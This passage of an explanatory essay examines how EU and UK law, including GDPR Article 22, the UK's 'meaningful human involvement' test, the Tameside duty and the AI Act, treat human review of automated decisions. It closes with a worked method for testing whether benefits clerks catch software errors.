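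The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German statute on scoring provided a valid exception. It did not find that OQ's score was wrong or that credit scoring is illegal. In February 2025, the CJEU also limited the use of trade secrecy as a reason to withhold an explanation. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must take any claim of trade secrecy to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

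A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the SCHUFA ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. Counting refusals will not always show which it is, because people with low scores often have low incomes too, and a careful loan officer might have refused them anyway.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a bank's cutoff would be more informative. Suppose the cutoff is 600, and the bank lends to 85% of applicants who score between 600 and 604 but only 5% of those between 595 and 599. The two groups' finances are probably almost the same, so the score must account for most of the difference. If loan officers really weighed each application, the approval rate would rise much more gradually with the score.

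Organisations can't escape Article 22 by having someone approve every score without looking. In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review", as Rijo recounts. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber about €825 million for automatically deactivating the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Because the authority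 treated these decisions as fully automated, the case does not settle how much review would have been enough.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

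Organisations may now make most significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

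The statute does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts. In its draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists five things the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point when this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
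- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision, so checking a sample is not enough. The human must act before the decision takes effect, and designing the system or entering the data does not count. Organisations should also record how the person was involved.

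The benefits clerk fails this test. She has the authority to reject a recommendation, but nobody has trained her to understand the software or shown her what its recommendation is based on. Her office would therefore have to treat its refusals as solely automated, even though she signs them. If the office used health data, as it would have to for a disability benefit, it would also need to meet the stricter conditions.

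The test is harder to apply to people like the naviHealth coordinators, who understood their patients but reportedly risked dismissal for departing from a prediction. A British employer with a similar target could point to trained staff who review every case and have formal authority to change the outcome. The ICO's criteria do not mention staff targets, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that staff lack real authority to change an outcome if they may lose their jobs for doing so.

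The test also determines which rights an applicant has. Suppose one office refuses an application automatically, and another has a clerk sign the same refusal. The first applicant is entitled to all four safeguards. If the second office persuades the regulator that its clerk's involvement was meaningful, the second applicant loses them, even if the clerk contributed nothing. Other laws may still protect the second applicant. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in UK public bodies, notes that these laws impose human review and transparency obligations on many decisions outside the rules.

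ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations do not yet apply the idea of meaningful involvement consistently. The guidance meant to help them was still unfinished in November 2026, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's publications on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

### What an authority knew about its software

Public bodies in England may also have to show that they had good reason to rely on a system. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) bases this argument on a 1976 dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones. It therefore had to select pupils before the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary judged that the council was acting unreasonably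 and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

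Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on AI should inquire into the system as well as the individual case. A benefits office, for example, would need to know how reliable its software is and whether it suits the kind of claim in question. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives councils similar advice in *AI in local decision making*. It warns that councils may struggle to defend their decisions if they cannot explain the source and quality of important inputs.

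The *Tameside* duty could apply even when a human is meaningfully involved. A clerk might spend an hour on each file and understand the software's explanation, while her office has no evidence that the software's predictions are accurate. The data protection rules could count her decision as human, but on Huq's argument a court might still find that the office had not made adequate inquiries.

The duty is not very demanding, though. Courts let authorities decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. An office that bought software after reading only a sales brochure might lose, but one that relied on the supplier's tests from another city might win, even if testing the software on its own files would have been sensible. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig wants courts to consider stricter review where AI threatens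 fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is flexible enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less rational it is to know nothing about the system's reliability.

The duty also falls on the authority as a whole, so an office whose manager had studied good test results could probably satisfy a court even if the clerk had never seen them.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

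The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone complains about a decision. It divides the duties for high-risk systems between the *provider*, which supplies a system it has developed or commissioned, and the *deployer*, which uses it. High-risk systems include software that assesses applicants for jobs or public benefits.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

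- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). A provider could satisfy Article 14 by giving the clerk's software a clear display and a working "reject" button. The office, as the deployer, would then have to train her and make sure she could use the button without being punished.

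Together, the two articles cover much of what a person needs to evaluate and override an AI. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act leaves too much of the problem of automation bias to providers and does not adequately address its causes in design and context. A provider can warn the clerk that people tend to trust software too much, but it cannot give her more time per file or change how her manager evaluates her. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to enable awareness to be hard to enforce. A clerk who can define automation bias in a training quiz could still accept a wrong recommendation.

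When software identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a street camera, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. But if the software confuses two people because they look alike, both reviewers may make the same mistake, and the figure could then be close to 30%.

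None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU adopted an amending law on 8 July and published it on 24 July, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in employment or law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for safety components covered by existing EU product laws. Legislators wanted more time to prepare the technical standards that would clarify the rules.

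Deployers may need the time too. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Once those obligations apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that restrict decisions made solely by machines, require that officials keep their discretion, or require meaningful human input. His first objection is that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases.

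His second objection, which follows from the first, is that if oversight doesn't work, promising it makes a flawed system look safe. A city that wanted to use an unreliable program to detect benefit fraud could answer its critics by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. The caseworker would then be blamed for the program's mistakes, and nobody would have to explain why the city needed the program.

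Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for this decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Defenders of oversight rules can argue that Green's evidence comes largely from people who were poorly equipped to oversee AI. The AI Act requires more than a person at the end of the process, and Dennstädt and colleagues regard training and well-organised oversight as ways to reduce automation bias. The quiz players lend this argument some support, since they got quick feedback and were far better at judging their AI teammates than the physicians were at judging the heart-sound classifier. But this only shows that some arrangements work, so a hospital would still need evidence that its own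 does.

Another reply is that human oversight is meant to be one safeguard among several. Articles 9 to 13 and 15 of the Act also require risk management, good data, documentation, accuracy and security, and oversight deals with the risks that remain. If a provider takes these duties seriously, the caseworker won't have to make up for a very poor program. Green worries that an organisation under pressure will instead treat the caseworker as a reason to accept a weaker program.

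Defenders can also appeal to values other than accuracy. Rijo says Article 22 is meant to keep a human answerable for decisions that change lives. But it would be unfair to hold someone answerable for a decision she could not change.

Johann Laux, Ruschemeier's co-author on the automation bias paper, takes a middle position in an earlier article. He accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes to "institutionalise distrust" in them, for example by making them justify their decisions and having others review them. This would help if the reviewers had better information than the overseers, but reviewers who saw only the same recommendation would probably repeat the same mistakes.

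Green is right about the burden of proof, at least for public agencies. An applicant can't choose a different benefits office, and only the agency has the files needed to test its staff. The strongest argument against him is that if caseworkers make more mistakes without software than with it, a year of testing means a year of avoidable errors. That is a good reason to keep tests short and to compare any new system with the one it would replace rather than with perfection.

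### Testing whether oversight works

The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that although companies must appoint a competent person with authority, "nobody says" how to do this or how to enforce it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a trade-off between two ways of checking compliance. An inspector with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course, but may approve oversight that doesn't work. An experiment can measure whether oversight works, but it costs more, and its results may not apply to another workplace.

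An experiment need not be very expensive. The benefits office could take 600 closed files and have experienced caseworkers decide the right answers without seeing the software's recommendations. It would attach a wrong recommendation to 100 of the files and the right one to the other 500. It would then change the names and mix the files with 4,400 ordinary ones over several weeks. If the software is usually wrong in 10% of cases, the clerks would see errors in 10.8% of the combined files, so the test would hardly change their work. The office would tell clerks that a test was under way but not which files were in it, and would make sure that no real applicant received a test decision.

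Suppose the results were as follows:

| Test files | Number | Rejected by clerks | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 79% |
| Right recommendation | 500 | 20 | 4% | 2.5% to 6% |

A clerk who rejected everything would catch 100% of the errors, so the office needs the second row as well as the 70% catch rate to judge whether review helps. In 1,000 ordinary files with 100 errors, these clerks would correct 70 errors and spoil 36 of the 900 right answers, raising the number of correct decisions from 900 to 934. Even at the unfavourable ends of both ranges, they would correct 60 and spoil about 55, so their review would still help slightly.

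The test needs more right recommendations than wrong ones because the software is usually right, so a small change in the rate of false alarms affects many files. If the office had included only 100 right recommendations and the clerks had rejected four, their true rate of false alarms could plausibly have been as high as 10%. They might then have been spoiling 90 right answers for every 70 wrong ones they corrected, and the office could not have told whether their review did any good.

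The office should repeat the test when the workload changes and after major software updates. If an update made the software right 98% of the time, clerks who kept rejecting its answers at the same rates would correct 14 errors in 1,000 files and replace about 39 right answers with wrong ones.

The results could be misleading if the planted errors are easier to spot than the ones the software really makes. Anyone would notice a pensioner recorded as four years old, for example. The office could find realistic errors by looking at successful appeals and re-examining a random sample of old decisions. A test on individual files also cannot cover a bias like the one in Herbert's hiring program.

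The office should also follow each rejected file to the final decision. If the clerks reject 70 wrong recommendations but supervisors reinstate 30 of them, the office has caught only 40. A test that covered only the clerks' decisions would measure whether they could evaluate the software, but not whether they could override it.

These results are much better for judging the office's arrangements than individual clerks. With ten clerks, each would see about ten planted errors. Even if all were equally good and caught 70% on average, there would be a 38% chance that at least one caught four or fewer. A manager who disciplined that person would probably be punishing bad luck, and would teach the others to reject more recommendations, right or wrong.

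If the clerks failed the test, the office could give them more time and better information and test them again. It could also keep them to hear applicants and explain refusals, which may be worth doing for its own sake. But it could no longer cite their review as protection against the software's mistakes. It would have to justify using the software by the software's own error rate, and in Britain it should tell applicants that a machine made the decision and give them the safeguards that apply to such decisions.
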